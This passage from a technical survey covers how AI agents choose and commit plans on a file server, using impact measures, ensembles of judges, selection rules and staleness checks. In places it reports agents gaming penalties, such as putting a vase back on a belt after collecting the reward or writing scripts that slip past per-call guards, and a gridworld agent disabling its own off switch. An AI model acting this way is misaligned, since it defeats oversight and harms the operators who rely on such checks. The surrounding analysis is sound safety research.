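An agent can also lower its number of calls without changing what it does. If it puts all of plan B into one script, 120 calls become one, but the script still changes 80 files. The script may well be more dangerous, because a guard that checks each call can no longer stop the agent between a failed copy and the deletion of the original. Merging can also help, as when a database runs several changes as one transaction, which can't stop halfway. The number of calls falls in both cases. If developers reward agents for making few calls, agents will probably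 write more scripts, whether or not the scripts are safer.

### Relative reachability

The backup example suggests measuring which situations remain possible after a plan, instead of how much the plan changed. Researchers developed such impact measures to keep agents from causing side effects that nobody had thought to forbid. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

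$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ under strategy $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in state $y$, lower if $y$ is many steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states $s$ in the set of possible states $\mathcal{S}$:

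$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and $s'_t$ is a baseline for comparison. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, use the untouched server as the baseline, and consider only the term for returning to that state. After plan A, the state is unreachable and the loss is 1. With the backup, two commands lead back to it, one to restore the folder and one to remove the backup. Reachability is then $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$, and the loss is only 0.02. The measure also takes account of how much is lost, unlike a simple flag for irreversible actions, which would treat breaking one vase and breaking a hundred as equally bad.

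Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting state is the server before the plan ran. A before-and-after count uses this baseline, so changes that other programs made in the meantime are counted as effects of the plan. The inaction baseline is the server as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. An extra copy of the server, with no plan run on it, could provide this baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes the agent took all its earlier actions and skipped only the latest one.

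They recommend the stepwise inaction baseline because the inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own work. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as an impact, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Stepwise inaction penalizes each change only once, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

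The exact calculation compares all pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues consider this infeasible for anything more complex than a gridworld, a small test environment made of squares. If each of the 4,000 files can be present or absent, the folder alone has $2^{4000}$ possible states, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The researchers suggest using a set of representative states instead, but someone would have to choose them.

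### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the penalty

$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)|$$

where $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward that the agent could expect for goal $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing at this step. The baseline is therefore stepwise inaction. The agent subtracts the penalty, after rescaling and weighting, from its reward for the task.

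Under attainable utility preservation, if one of the goals is to run payroll, deleting a single payroll file incurs a large penalty, while deleting 4,000 files that no goal requires incurs none. Counting the deleted objects would rank the two plans the other way round. The penalty also applies to gains in ability. For example, a plan that gives the agent's own account administrator rights changes one object and makes no state harder to reach, so relative reachability wouldn't penalise it, but attainable utility preservation would. The drawback is that attainable utility preservation also penalises useful improvements, such as freeing disk space, which helps with many goals.

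In tests on five gridworlds, attainable utility preservation avoided every side effect, while relative reachability in its original form failed two of the tests. In one of these, the agent disabled its own off switch. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to attainable utility preservation's baseline and its penalty on gains, and expect relative reachability to pass with the same choices. Attainable utility preservation worked even with only five random goals. This probably wouldn't carry over to a company server, where five random goals could easily all be unrelated to payroll.

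The method avoids comparing all pairs of states, but it needs an estimate of the best achievable result for every goal. Turner and colleagues' agent learned these estimates over 6,000 practice episodes of at most 20 steps, with five possible actions at each step. Detecting delayed harm adds computation. To detect that a deletion today breaks payroll next week, the method has to simulate the following days both with and without the deletion.

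*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the learned estimates with arbitrary scores, such as ratings from smaller models.

### Objections to impact measures

Doing nothing isn't always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving a car. The file server has the same problem. Its disk is almost full, so if the agent does nothing, programs may soon be unable to save their data. A plan that leads to the same failures would look harmless compared with doing nothing.

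Lindner and colleagues also object that the size of an impact doesn't measure its harm. They imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty never makes the agent prefer oxygen, and eventually makes it shut down the plant. Counting files has the same problem. Attainable utility preservation can distinguish the two kinds of waste if its goals reflect what people care about, but then somebody has to specify those goals, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

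A measure that judges a plan one action at a time can also misjudge delayed effects. To estimate these effects, Turner and colleagues assume that the agent does nothing after each action. Lindner and colleagues compare this to considering a jump without being able to plan the landing. If plan C restarted its service with separate stop and start commands, the stop command would be penalized as if the service stayed down indefinitely. Simulating the whole plan before scoring it avoids this error, because the start command has run by then.

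## Several agents, several plans, and the choice among them

Once each plan has a risk score and an operation count, the agent chooses a plan by comparing these numbers. The fourth premise is that the agent picks the better plan this way. This can fail because the comparison rule gives the numbers the wrong weights, or because none of the candidates is good.

### Where the candidates come from

The simplest ensemble is one agent that attempts the task several times. Because language models generate text partly at random, repeated attempts can produce different plans. A developer can also use several different models or vary the instructions, for example by asking one agent for the quickest plan and another for the easiest to reverse.

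Five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of producing a safe plan, would produce at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%$. The probability is lower when the same model makes all five, because its attempts are far from independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that models often concentrate on a single wrong answer, which further samples only reinforce. The correlation among samples was between 0.53 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that a model gets each question either always right or always wrong. If a model usually frees space by deleting the oldest folder, ten samples may well all be versions of plan A.

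Changing the instructions may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five small models judge pairs of answers both by comparing them directly and by rating each one first. On the main dataset, judges with the same kind of instructions shared no more errors than judges with different kinds. But both kinds asked for the same verdict. Asking for a reversible plan changes the goal, so it should have more effect.

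### Behavior Judge: choosing among finished runs

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, built a system that chooses among several complete attempts at a desktop task. They now call it Behavior Judge, but the first version, from October 2025, used the name Behavior Best-of-N. It has four steps:

1. Several agents carry out the whole task, each in its own virtual machine, and all from the same starting state.
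2. For every action, a model looks at the screenshots from before and after and writes down what changed. For clicks, it also gets a marker on the first image and an enlarged detail of the second, because a click that misses its button is easy to overlook.
3. The software joins these facts into a short narrative of each run and adds the first and last screenshots.
4. A judge model reads all the narratives side by side and picks one run.

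The main test used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. A single GPT-5 run succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, and choosing among ten runs raised this to 69.9%. Choosing among five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 72.6%, about the same as the 72.36% reported for people.

Comparing runs side by side seems to be important. When Behavior Judge compared ten runs from the weaker GPT-5 Mini, the success rate was 60.2%. An adapted version of WebJudge, another judge, graded each run separately from 1 to 5 and picked the one with the highest grade. Its success rate was 50.4%, hardly better than the 49.8% for a single run. WebJudge was originally for web tasks, which may explain part of the gap, and a five-point scale can easily leave several runs tied for first place. Still, when any procedure scores plans one at a time, its scores may be good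 enough to reject terrible plans but too coarse to rank the others.

On 159 of the tasks, the ten GPT-5 runs included both successes and failures, so the judge's choice mattered. It picked a successful run 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's checking scripts. The scripts check for only one solution per task, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the choices marked as wrong and accepted many of them, which raised the figure to 92.8%. Reviewing the choices that the scripts had accepted might have lowered it.

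Eight of the 12 remaining mistakes came from false narratives, including one that missed the minus sign in −17. In the other four, the agent completed the task with code, failed to recognise that it had, and then overwrote the result by hand. These failed runs had more detailed narratives than the successful ones, and the judge chose them. A judge swayed by detail might also favour plan B over plan C simply because B's 120 operations give it more to read.

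Behavior Judge needs independent runs from the same initial state. Virtual machines can provide this, and BranchFS's BestOfN pattern can too when only files matter. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that even runs on separate machines can interfere with each other through a shared email account, cloud folder or shopping cart.

The system selects for success at the task, not safety. The judge's job is to decide which run better completes the user's request. If several runs meet the guidelines equally well, it should consider which is more efficient or cleaner. Under one guideline it should prefer the safest option, but only when the user has expressed safety concerns. An administrator who just asks for more free space would therefore probably get plan A. The narratives add to the problem because they keep only changes relevant to the task, and a payroll failure isn't relevant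 to freeing space. Developers could have the narratives record side effects and tell the judge to look for harm, but these experiments did not test this.

### When agents make the same mistakes

Agreement among several agents is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim express the loss of evidence as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

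Here $n$ is the actual number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would count as only $1/0.56 \approx 1.8$ independent ones. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, the average judge was right 71% of the time, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time. The effective number describes how much evidence the votes contain, and Hossain et al. caution that it doesn't predict the majority's accuracy.

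Better models don't solve this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas chance would produce 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

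Probability forecasts resemble risk scores more closely than multiple-choice answers do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging such forecasts removes only the part of the error that differs between them. If three models each rate plan A's risk at 0.02 because none of them has seen the payroll script, their average is also 0.02.

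Using models from different companies is a common remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found almost the same correlation for frontier models from one provider (0.40) as for those from different providers (0.42). The correlation also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between the scores of the same three models ranged from −0.45 on a molecule-design task to 0.50 on a route-planning task. A developer who wants a diverse ensemble for file servers therefore has to measure the ensemble's errors on file-server tasks.

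### How often every candidate is bad

When several agents propose plans, the important figure is how often they all fail on the same task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls this rate $\beta$. If the ensemble must pick one of its members' answers, its accuracy can't exceed $1 - \beta$, however good the selection is.

Pairwise correlations cannot determine $\beta$ for three or more models. Chen illustrates the difficulty with a simple model in which a fraction $\pi$ of tasks defeats every agent, and on all other tasks each agent fails independently with probability $\alpha_0$. With $m$ agents, the rate of joint failure is

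$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1 - \pi)\,\alpha_0^m$$

Suppose that 5% of clean-up tasks contain a trap that no agent notices, like the payroll job, and that each agent independently proposes a bad plan for 20% of the other tasks. One agent then fails on 24% of all tasks, three agents all fail on 5.8%, and ten all fail on 5.0%. More agents would barely lower that rate.

In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), and all 18 models in a coding test failed on the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%). These are small numbers from a single-author company preprint. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the options and had them write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of 79 questions. A list of options lets some model pick the right answer by luck. Planning offers no such list, so joint failures are probably a more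 serious problem there.

Adding different models can still help, as these results from Behavior Judge show. Each row is based on four runs per task, split equally among the models.

| Source of the runs | At least one run succeeded (%) | Chosen run succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.7 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
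| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 74.1 | 64.9 |
| These three models and Gemini 3 | 80.5 | 68.4 |

Mixing runs from all four models was the most likely to yield at least one success, but the run the judge chose succeeded less often than when all the runs came from Opus 4.5. Weaker models add bad runs that the judge may choose. With 361 tasks, the two-point gap could also be due to chance.

Voting has the same trade-off. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen found that mixed groups of three usually voted less accurately than their best member. Among models of similar quality, however, three different models beat three samples from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

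A weak model can therefore be useful for suggesting plans or raising objections even if its vote would do more harm than good. If it warns that another program might read the old folder, the agent can test the warning on the copy instead of deciding how much to trust it.

### More discussion or more information

Agents can discuss what they already know about a plan, or they can find out something new. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate the two by writing the probability of a wrong decision as

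$$V(H) + e(H)$$

where $H$ is the available information, $V(H)$ is the error rate of the best possible decision based on it, and $e(H)$ is the additional error from using the information badly. Rereading, debate and checking each other's arithmetic can reduce $e(H)$. Only new information can reduce $V(H)$.

Suppose that one old folder in ten is still in use, and nothing in the agents' input shows which. The best strategy is then to answer "no" every time to "Is this folder in use?", which is wrong 10% of the time. Five agents could debate for hours without lowering that error rate. Running a plan on a copy of the system that includes the payroll job can show whether the folder is in use.

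Ao and colleagues tested the distinction on eight scheduling tasks. Specialist agents read the full records of outside service providers and passed short reports to a planner, which assigned the appointments. The planner got five of the eight assignments right. A reviewer that saw the proposed assignment and the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could also open the full records got all eight right, opening 2.25 records on average.

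By listing every situation compatible with the reports, Ao and colleagues confirmed that the planner and the first reviewer had already made the best possible decisions. $e(H)$ could not be reduced further, so the experiment shows the case where all remaining error comes from missing facts. A second reader would be more useful if the first had overlooked something in the reports. Ao and colleagues also assume that the records are accurate, but a copy of a server may not be.

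They also provide a test for when an agent can safely stop gathering information, which is once some action is correct in every situation that is still possible. For example, plan A is acceptable only if nothing needs the old folder, but plan C doesn't touch the folder. If C frees enough space and its other risks are acceptable, the agent can choose it without settling the question about payroll.

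### Four rules for plans A, B and C

Plan A from the earlier example has a risk score of 0.20 and makes 1 tool call, plan B has a score of 0.02 and makes 120 calls, and plan C has a score of 0.03 and makes 12 calls. Even if all these numbers are correct, the choice of plan depends on the selection rule.

| Rule | Chosen plan |
|---|---|
| Fewest operations | A |
| Lowest risk | B |
| Risk of at most 0.05, then fewest operations | C |
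| Lowest sum of risk and a charge per operation | A, B or C |

The first rule doesn't account for a 20% chance of wrong wages. The second adds 108 operations to reduce the risk by 0.01, a difference that may well be smaller than the error in the scores.

The third rule sets a risk ceiling and uses the operation count only to choose among plans that don't exceed it. Any ceiling from 0.03 up to just under 0.20 gives C, so the administrator doesn't have to set it precisely. A ceiling from 0.02 up to just under 0.03 gives B, and a lower one excludes every plan. But the rule ignores all differences in risk below the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.05, it would choose a plan with a risk of 0.049 and 10 operations over one with a risk of 0.001 and 11 operations.

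The last rule chooses the plan with the lowest value of

$$R + wk$$

where $R$ is the risk, $k$ is the number of operations and $w$ is the charge for each operation. B ties with C when $0.02 + 120w = 0.03 + 12w$, which gives $w \approx 0.00009$. C ties with A when $0.03 + 12w = 0.20 + w$, which gives $w \approx 0.0155$. B wins below the lower value, A wins above the higher one, and C wins between them. Since the higher value is about 167 times the lower one, C is a fairly robust choice here too.

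Choosing A under this rule means accepting 0.17 more risk to save 11 operations, which is hard to justify if an operation takes a few seconds. The charge should cover only what the risk score leaves out, such as time and review effort. If B's risk score already includes the chance that one of its 120 operations fails, a charge for that chance counts it twice.

### Pareto dominance

One plan Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Whatever their priorities, the administrator can discard a dominated plan without setting a weight or a ceiling, as long as the criteria cover everything that matters.

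No plan here dominates another. A has the fewest operations but the highest risk, B has the lowest risk but the most operations, and C is between them on both. This result depends on counting each tool call as an operation. If we instead count the distinct objects that a plan changes, the counts are 4,000 for A, 80 for B and 12 for C. B and C then both dominate A, because they have lower risks and lower counts, but neither dominates the other.

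A penalty per operation always selects a plan that no other plan dominates, but a risk ceiling can select some undominated plans that no penalty would. If C had a risk of 0.19, it would still have fewer operations than B and less risk than A, so neither would dominate it. But it would beat A only with a penalty below 0.0009 and B only with a penalty above 0.0016, so no penalty would select it. A risk ceiling of 0.195 would select it, because A would exceed the ceiling and C has fewer operations than B.

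### Testing plans under the same conditions

The rules above treat the scores as exact, but scores from simulations contain random errors. If two scores each have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and these errors have correlation $r$, the standard deviation of the difference between the scores is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Suppose the risk scores of B and C, 0.02 and 0.03, each have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, C will look safer than B about 24% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, this happens about 6% of the time.

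An agent can produce this correlation by testing every plan under the same conditions, for example on the same 20 simulated working days. A busy day makes both plans riskier, because more files may change while plan B copies them, and plan C's restart interrupts more people. If B is tested on busy days and C on quiet ones, the difference between their results is partly due to the days.

Simulating all the plans under the same conditions helps rank them, but it doesn't help determine whether a plan's risk is below a fixed ceiling. If the simulation underestimates every plan's risk by 0.03, the ranking stays the same, but a plan with a true risk of 0.07 gets an estimate of 0.04 and passes a ceiling of 0.05.

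### Why the lowest score is too low

Having more candidate plans increases the chance that one of them is safe, but also the chance that one only looks safe. When an agent picks the plan with the lowest of many noisy scores, it tends to pick one whose score is too low. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose that ten plans each have a true risk of 5%, and that each plan's score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest score averages $5 - 1.54 \times 2 \approx 1.9\%$, although all ten plans are equally risky.

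| Number of plans | Average lowest score (%) | Chance that at least one plan scores below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.0 | nearly 100% |

The last column is more worrying. A ceiling of 3% should exclude all of these plans, and it rejects a single plan 84% of the time. With ten candidates, at least one passes 82% of the time. An agent that keeps generating plans until one passes will almost always find one, even if none is safe enough.

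The remedy is to score the chosen plan again using new simulation runs. The new score averages the true 5% and has a 16% chance of falling below 3%, so with ten candidates, a bad plan passes both checks only about 13% of the time. If the chosen plan fails the second check, trying the runner-up and then the next plan would gradually bring the problem back.

Fresh runs correct only for errors due to chance. If the copy lacks the payroll job, plan A will pass the second check as easily as the first. Similarly, if Behavior Judge favours a failed run because its narrative is detailed, running the same judge again may repeat the mistake.

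### When to choose none of the plans

One reason to reject every plan is that all of them break a rule. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that cause harm by pursuing a goal too single-mindedly, such as one that is told to delete as many files as possible and tries to delete protected ones.

LCO first has the language model write three to five specific safety constraints for the task. The model then produces several candidates and scores them. It combines parts of the good ones and changes parts of the bad ones, a method borrowed from genetic algorithms. On the file server, a combination of A and B could archive the old folder with one command, verify the archive with another and delete the folder with a third. GPT-4o ranks the resulting candidates for safety and usefulness, and if they all violate the constraints, the agent stops without acting.

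In Wan and colleagues' tests with simulated tools, LCO reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0% with GPT-4 and from 21.5% to 4.2% with Qwen2.5-72B. Helpfulness fell slightly with GPT-4, from 7.57 to 7.28, and rose slightly with Qwen. These models are old, and GPT-4 detected the unsafe behaviour while the closely related GPT-4o helped select the actions. If the two share blind spots, the results overstate LCO's benefit. Wan and colleagues also report LCO's rate of unsafe behaviour with GPT-3.5 inconsistently, as 7.0% in the main results and 2.1% in a later comparison.

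Disagreement is another reason to wait. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, use it in a system that plans how to restore a network after a cyberattack. The language model proposes $N$ actions and predicts how long the recovery would take after each of them. The system then calculates the consistency of these predictions as

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(T^i - \bar{T}\right)^2\right)$$

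where $T^i$ is the predicted remaining time after action $i$, $\bar{T}$ is the average, and $\beta$ sets how strongly disagreement counts (it is unrelated to Chen's failure rate). The value is 1 if all the predictions agree and approaches 0 as they spread out. If $\lambda$ is above a threshold $\gamma$, the system takes the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it takes none of them. It tries the one that it would have chosen in a digital twin, which is a virtual replica of the network, and gives the result to the model, which then proposes new actions.

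This test works better for several predictions about the same plan than for comparing A, B and C directly, which it isn't suitable for because good plans can take very different amounts of time. In an earlier example, a model graded the harm from plan A as 0, 0, 0 and 3, and from plan C as 1 every time. With $\beta = 1$, plan C has a consistency of 1 and plan A has $e^{-1.69} \approx 0.18$. With a threshold of 0.5, plan A would go to a trial on the copy, which could reveal whether the single 3 was right.

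The threshold is set with much the same calculation as in DreamGuard, which applies it to safe runs to limit false alarms. Hammar and colleagues instead apply it to past cases in which the system would have chosen a useless or counterproductive action. This limits the share of bad actions that get through, for example to 5%, but not how often the system holds up a good action.

Hammar and colleagues count an action as bad if it doesn't shorten the expected recovery, so plan A might pass as quick and effective. To use the method for safety, a developer would need past cases of harmful plans. The test also can detect errors only if they vary between predictions. If all four gradings of plan A had left out payroll, each would have been 0, and their consistency would have been a perfect 1.

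An agent that chooses none of the plans should tell the administrator why each one failed and how long the remaining disk space is likely to last. If the only obstacle is that nobody knows whether payroll needs the folder, asking the finance department may help more than generating ten more plans.

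## From the simulated run to the real one

So far, the chosen plan has changed nothing on the live server. The fifth premise is that the plan that takes effect there is the one that was simulated. Software can transfer the plan's changes from the copy, replay the recorded actions on the live server, or have the agent carry out the task again.

| Way to commit | What stays the same | What can differ |
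|---|---|---|
| Transfer the changes | The contents of the changed files | Everything around those files |
| Replay the actions | The commands and their order | What the commands do |
| Run the agent again | The task, and perhaps the plan | The commands and what they do |

### Transferring changes and replaying actions

A transfer copies the tested result to the live system. If plan C compressed 11 logs in the copy, those 11 compressed files go to the live server, and no command runs again. But if a program has added entries to one of the logs since the copy was made, the transfer replaces that log with an older version and loses the new entries. A replay would compress the current log, including the new entries. BranchFS avoids this conflict by keeping the original read-only.

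Many plans also contain steps that have to run live because no transfer can cover them. Plan C's restart changes a running program, so the live service has to restart too. Chen and colleagues hold back messages in *Cordon*, and these also have to be sent live. If a plan releases two messages at commit, the first may go out and the second may fail. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) present *Atomix*, a system that decides when an agent's effects become permanent. They call a failure like this a partial commit and think it can't be ruled out when the messages go to unrelated services.

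A replay guarantees only that the same commands run in the same order, and their effects may differ from those in the simulation. If plan C's command compresses all logs older than 30 days, running it the next morning may include a twelfth log that the simulation never touched. If a colleague has since saved a document in the old folder, replaying plan A deletes that too. When a script checks a random sample of the archive copies, the live run may miss the damaged copy that the simulation found by chance. An accountant may also be in the middle of an entry when the live run restarts the service.

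A replay can be almost perfect in a closed environment. *The Replay Gap* (2026) re-ran the recorded first part of agents' sessions in fresh containers and compared the return codes, the numbers by which commands report success or failure. Only one of 11,702 differed. But a matching return code doesn't mean the command had the same effect, and nobody else was using those containers. *TrajEvolve* (2026), a training method that relies on replay, names simulated households and shops as suitable environments because nothing outside them influences their state, which is clearly not the case for a company server.

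### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

Running the agent again lets it adapt to whatever has changed, but it can also do something that nobody simulated. Even a rerun with the same model, prompt, settings and random seeds produced different text from the original in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), because graphics processors don't always compute the same result twice. Companies also change the models they host. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, therefore treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

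Giving the agent the tested plan as an instruction should help. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents follow such a plan. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B each wrote a plan for every task. An ordinary ReAct agent based on the same model then received the plan and worked through the task one action at a time. The tasks came from ALFWorld (household chores in a text world), Mind2Web and WebArena (websites) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair).

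A program counted a plan as followed if it could match every checkable step to one of the agent's actions in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Benchmark | Plans followed (%) | Plans of 4–5 steps (%) | Plans of 6–7 steps (%) | Plans of 8–10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Mind2Web | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
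| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |
| WebArena | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |

The exact figures may be unreliable. Oota and colleagues give the WebArena result as 66 to 69% in their text, which doesn't match their table. They also had two people judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with the two judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. Apparently it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan. Still, the decline with length is large, and the longest of these plans were far shorter than plan B.

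The test is also too lenient when an agent carries out a simulated plan for real. An agent that followed every step but deleted an extra folder would count as having followed the plan, although the simulation never tried that deletion. But some departures are sensible, such as skipping a step that turns out to be unnecessary.

Software can enforce the plan instead. Oota and colleagues built an executor that works through a fixed plan without revising it. With DeepSeek, it raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 48% to 56% but lowered it on WebArena from 47% to 37%, perhaps because websites respond in ways that a fixed plan doesn't allow for. Another executor raised the ALFWorld rate much more, to 92%, but it tries several plans and picks the best run, so this gain doesn't show the value of sticking to one plan. The fixed-plan executor often ran out of its allotted steps, and finished the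 whole plan in only 54 to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on the model.

After a plan passes simulation, a program could run the recorded tool calls one at a time, compare each result with the simulated one, and stop at the first difference. This works well for plan B, which can stop after any operation without losing a file. If plan C restarts its service with separate stop and start commands, stopping between them leaves the service down. The program would therefore need a list of safe stopping points.

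### When the copy is out of date

Suppose the software copies the server at 9:00 and the simulations take 20 minutes. No payroll run is due that morning, so the simulation doesn't include one, and plan A passes. At 9:10 someone starts payroll early, which needs the old folder. At 9:20 plan A takes effect and deletes the folder while payroll is reading it. The simulation's result may have been correct for the server as it was at 9:00, but it is now out of date.

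The environment can change between the simulation and the real run, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) addresses this problem in agents by fusing a tool call that checks something with the call that acts on it, so the model doesn't pause to think between them. This doesn't work for a 20-minute simulation, which can't fit into a single call. An approval from a person or a model can also go out of date before the agent acts. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that guards usually judge whether an action is acceptable at the time of the check and don't estimate how long the approval will stay valid.

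The remedy is to check again just before commit. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, do this in a system designed to speed up programming agents. While one tool call is running, TomasuLLM predicts the next ones and runs them early in copy-on-write sandboxes. When the agent reaches a predicted call, four checks decide whether it can use the early result:

1. Same action. The command that ran in the copy, including its arguments and working folder, is the one the agent now requests.
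2. Inputs still current. Every file that the command read still has the same contents. The record includes files that the command looked for and didn't find, so a newly created file can also invalidate the result.
3. Same observation. The recorded output is intact and has the form that a live run would have returned. Rules for each type of tool first remove details that vary anyway, such as running times.
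4. Effects still applicable. The recorded changes still fit the current state and lead to the recorded end state.

If all four checks pass, TomasuLLM either makes the copy the current state or applies the recorded changes to the current state. If any check fails, it discards the result and runs the command normally. This fallback is fine for saving time, but a safety system would have to simulate the plan again before running it.

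Yu and colleagues designed the checks to detect changes caused by the agent's own earlier actions, but the same comparison could detect changes made by someone else. Suppose someone edits one of plan B's 40 originals after the simulation. A transfer would archive the old version and delete the new one. The second check prevents this because the file's contents no longer match.

### What TomasuLLM assumes and costs

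The checks are valid only if a tool's result and effects depend solely on what the tool read. In that case, unchanged inputs guarantee an unchanged outcome, and the command doesn't need to run again. Clocks, random numbers and remote services violate this condition. TomasuLLM doesn't run a call early if it can't record everything the call depends on, or if the effects are irreversible. It also never restarts a service early. Plan C's restart and any upload to a cloud archive would therefore have to wait for the real run.

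Yu and colleagues examined 4,010 validation records from long programming sessions and found no early result that TomasuLLM had wrongly accepted. By the rule for clean runs, this puts the error rate below about 0.075% with 95% confidence, at least for similar work. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as an output that contained the time, and TomasuLLM accepted none of the affected results. This is good evidence that an accepted result matches what a normal run would have produced, but not that the result is harmless, since a command that would do damage in a normal run passes the checks just as easily.

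Recording what a call read and changed takes 0.1 to 1 second, comparing the inputs takes 0.05 to 2 seconds, and committing takes 0.5 to 5 seconds. The overhead of an early run, including the sandbox, is 1 to 3 seconds, or 8 to 12 if the call needs its own copy of some data. CPU time in the sandboxes rose by 56%, and the prediction models used nearly as much GPU time as the agent's own model, but agents worked about 1.3 times as fast. A plan that has already been simulated doesn't need these predictions, so checking it for staleness should add only seconds per call, though this could add up to several minutes over 120 separate calls.

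All four checks would still let plan A delete the folder at 9:20. Payroll only reads the files, so their contents stay the same, and the deletion still fits the current state. The checks compare what the plan read with what is there now, but plan A never read anything about payroll.

### Which changes should stop a plan

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested almost exactly this case. They compared guards for 16 operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting unused data or granting someone a role. Just before the agent's write, another program made a change. Some changes made the write unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit record, were harmless. All three guards in the table stopped every unsafe write that their designers had anticipated, but they differed in two other respects.

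| The guard blocks a write if | Harmless changes after which it blocked the write | Unanticipated dangers it missed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tracked data has changed | 100% | 2 |
| The object's version number has changed | 80% | 2 |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 5 |

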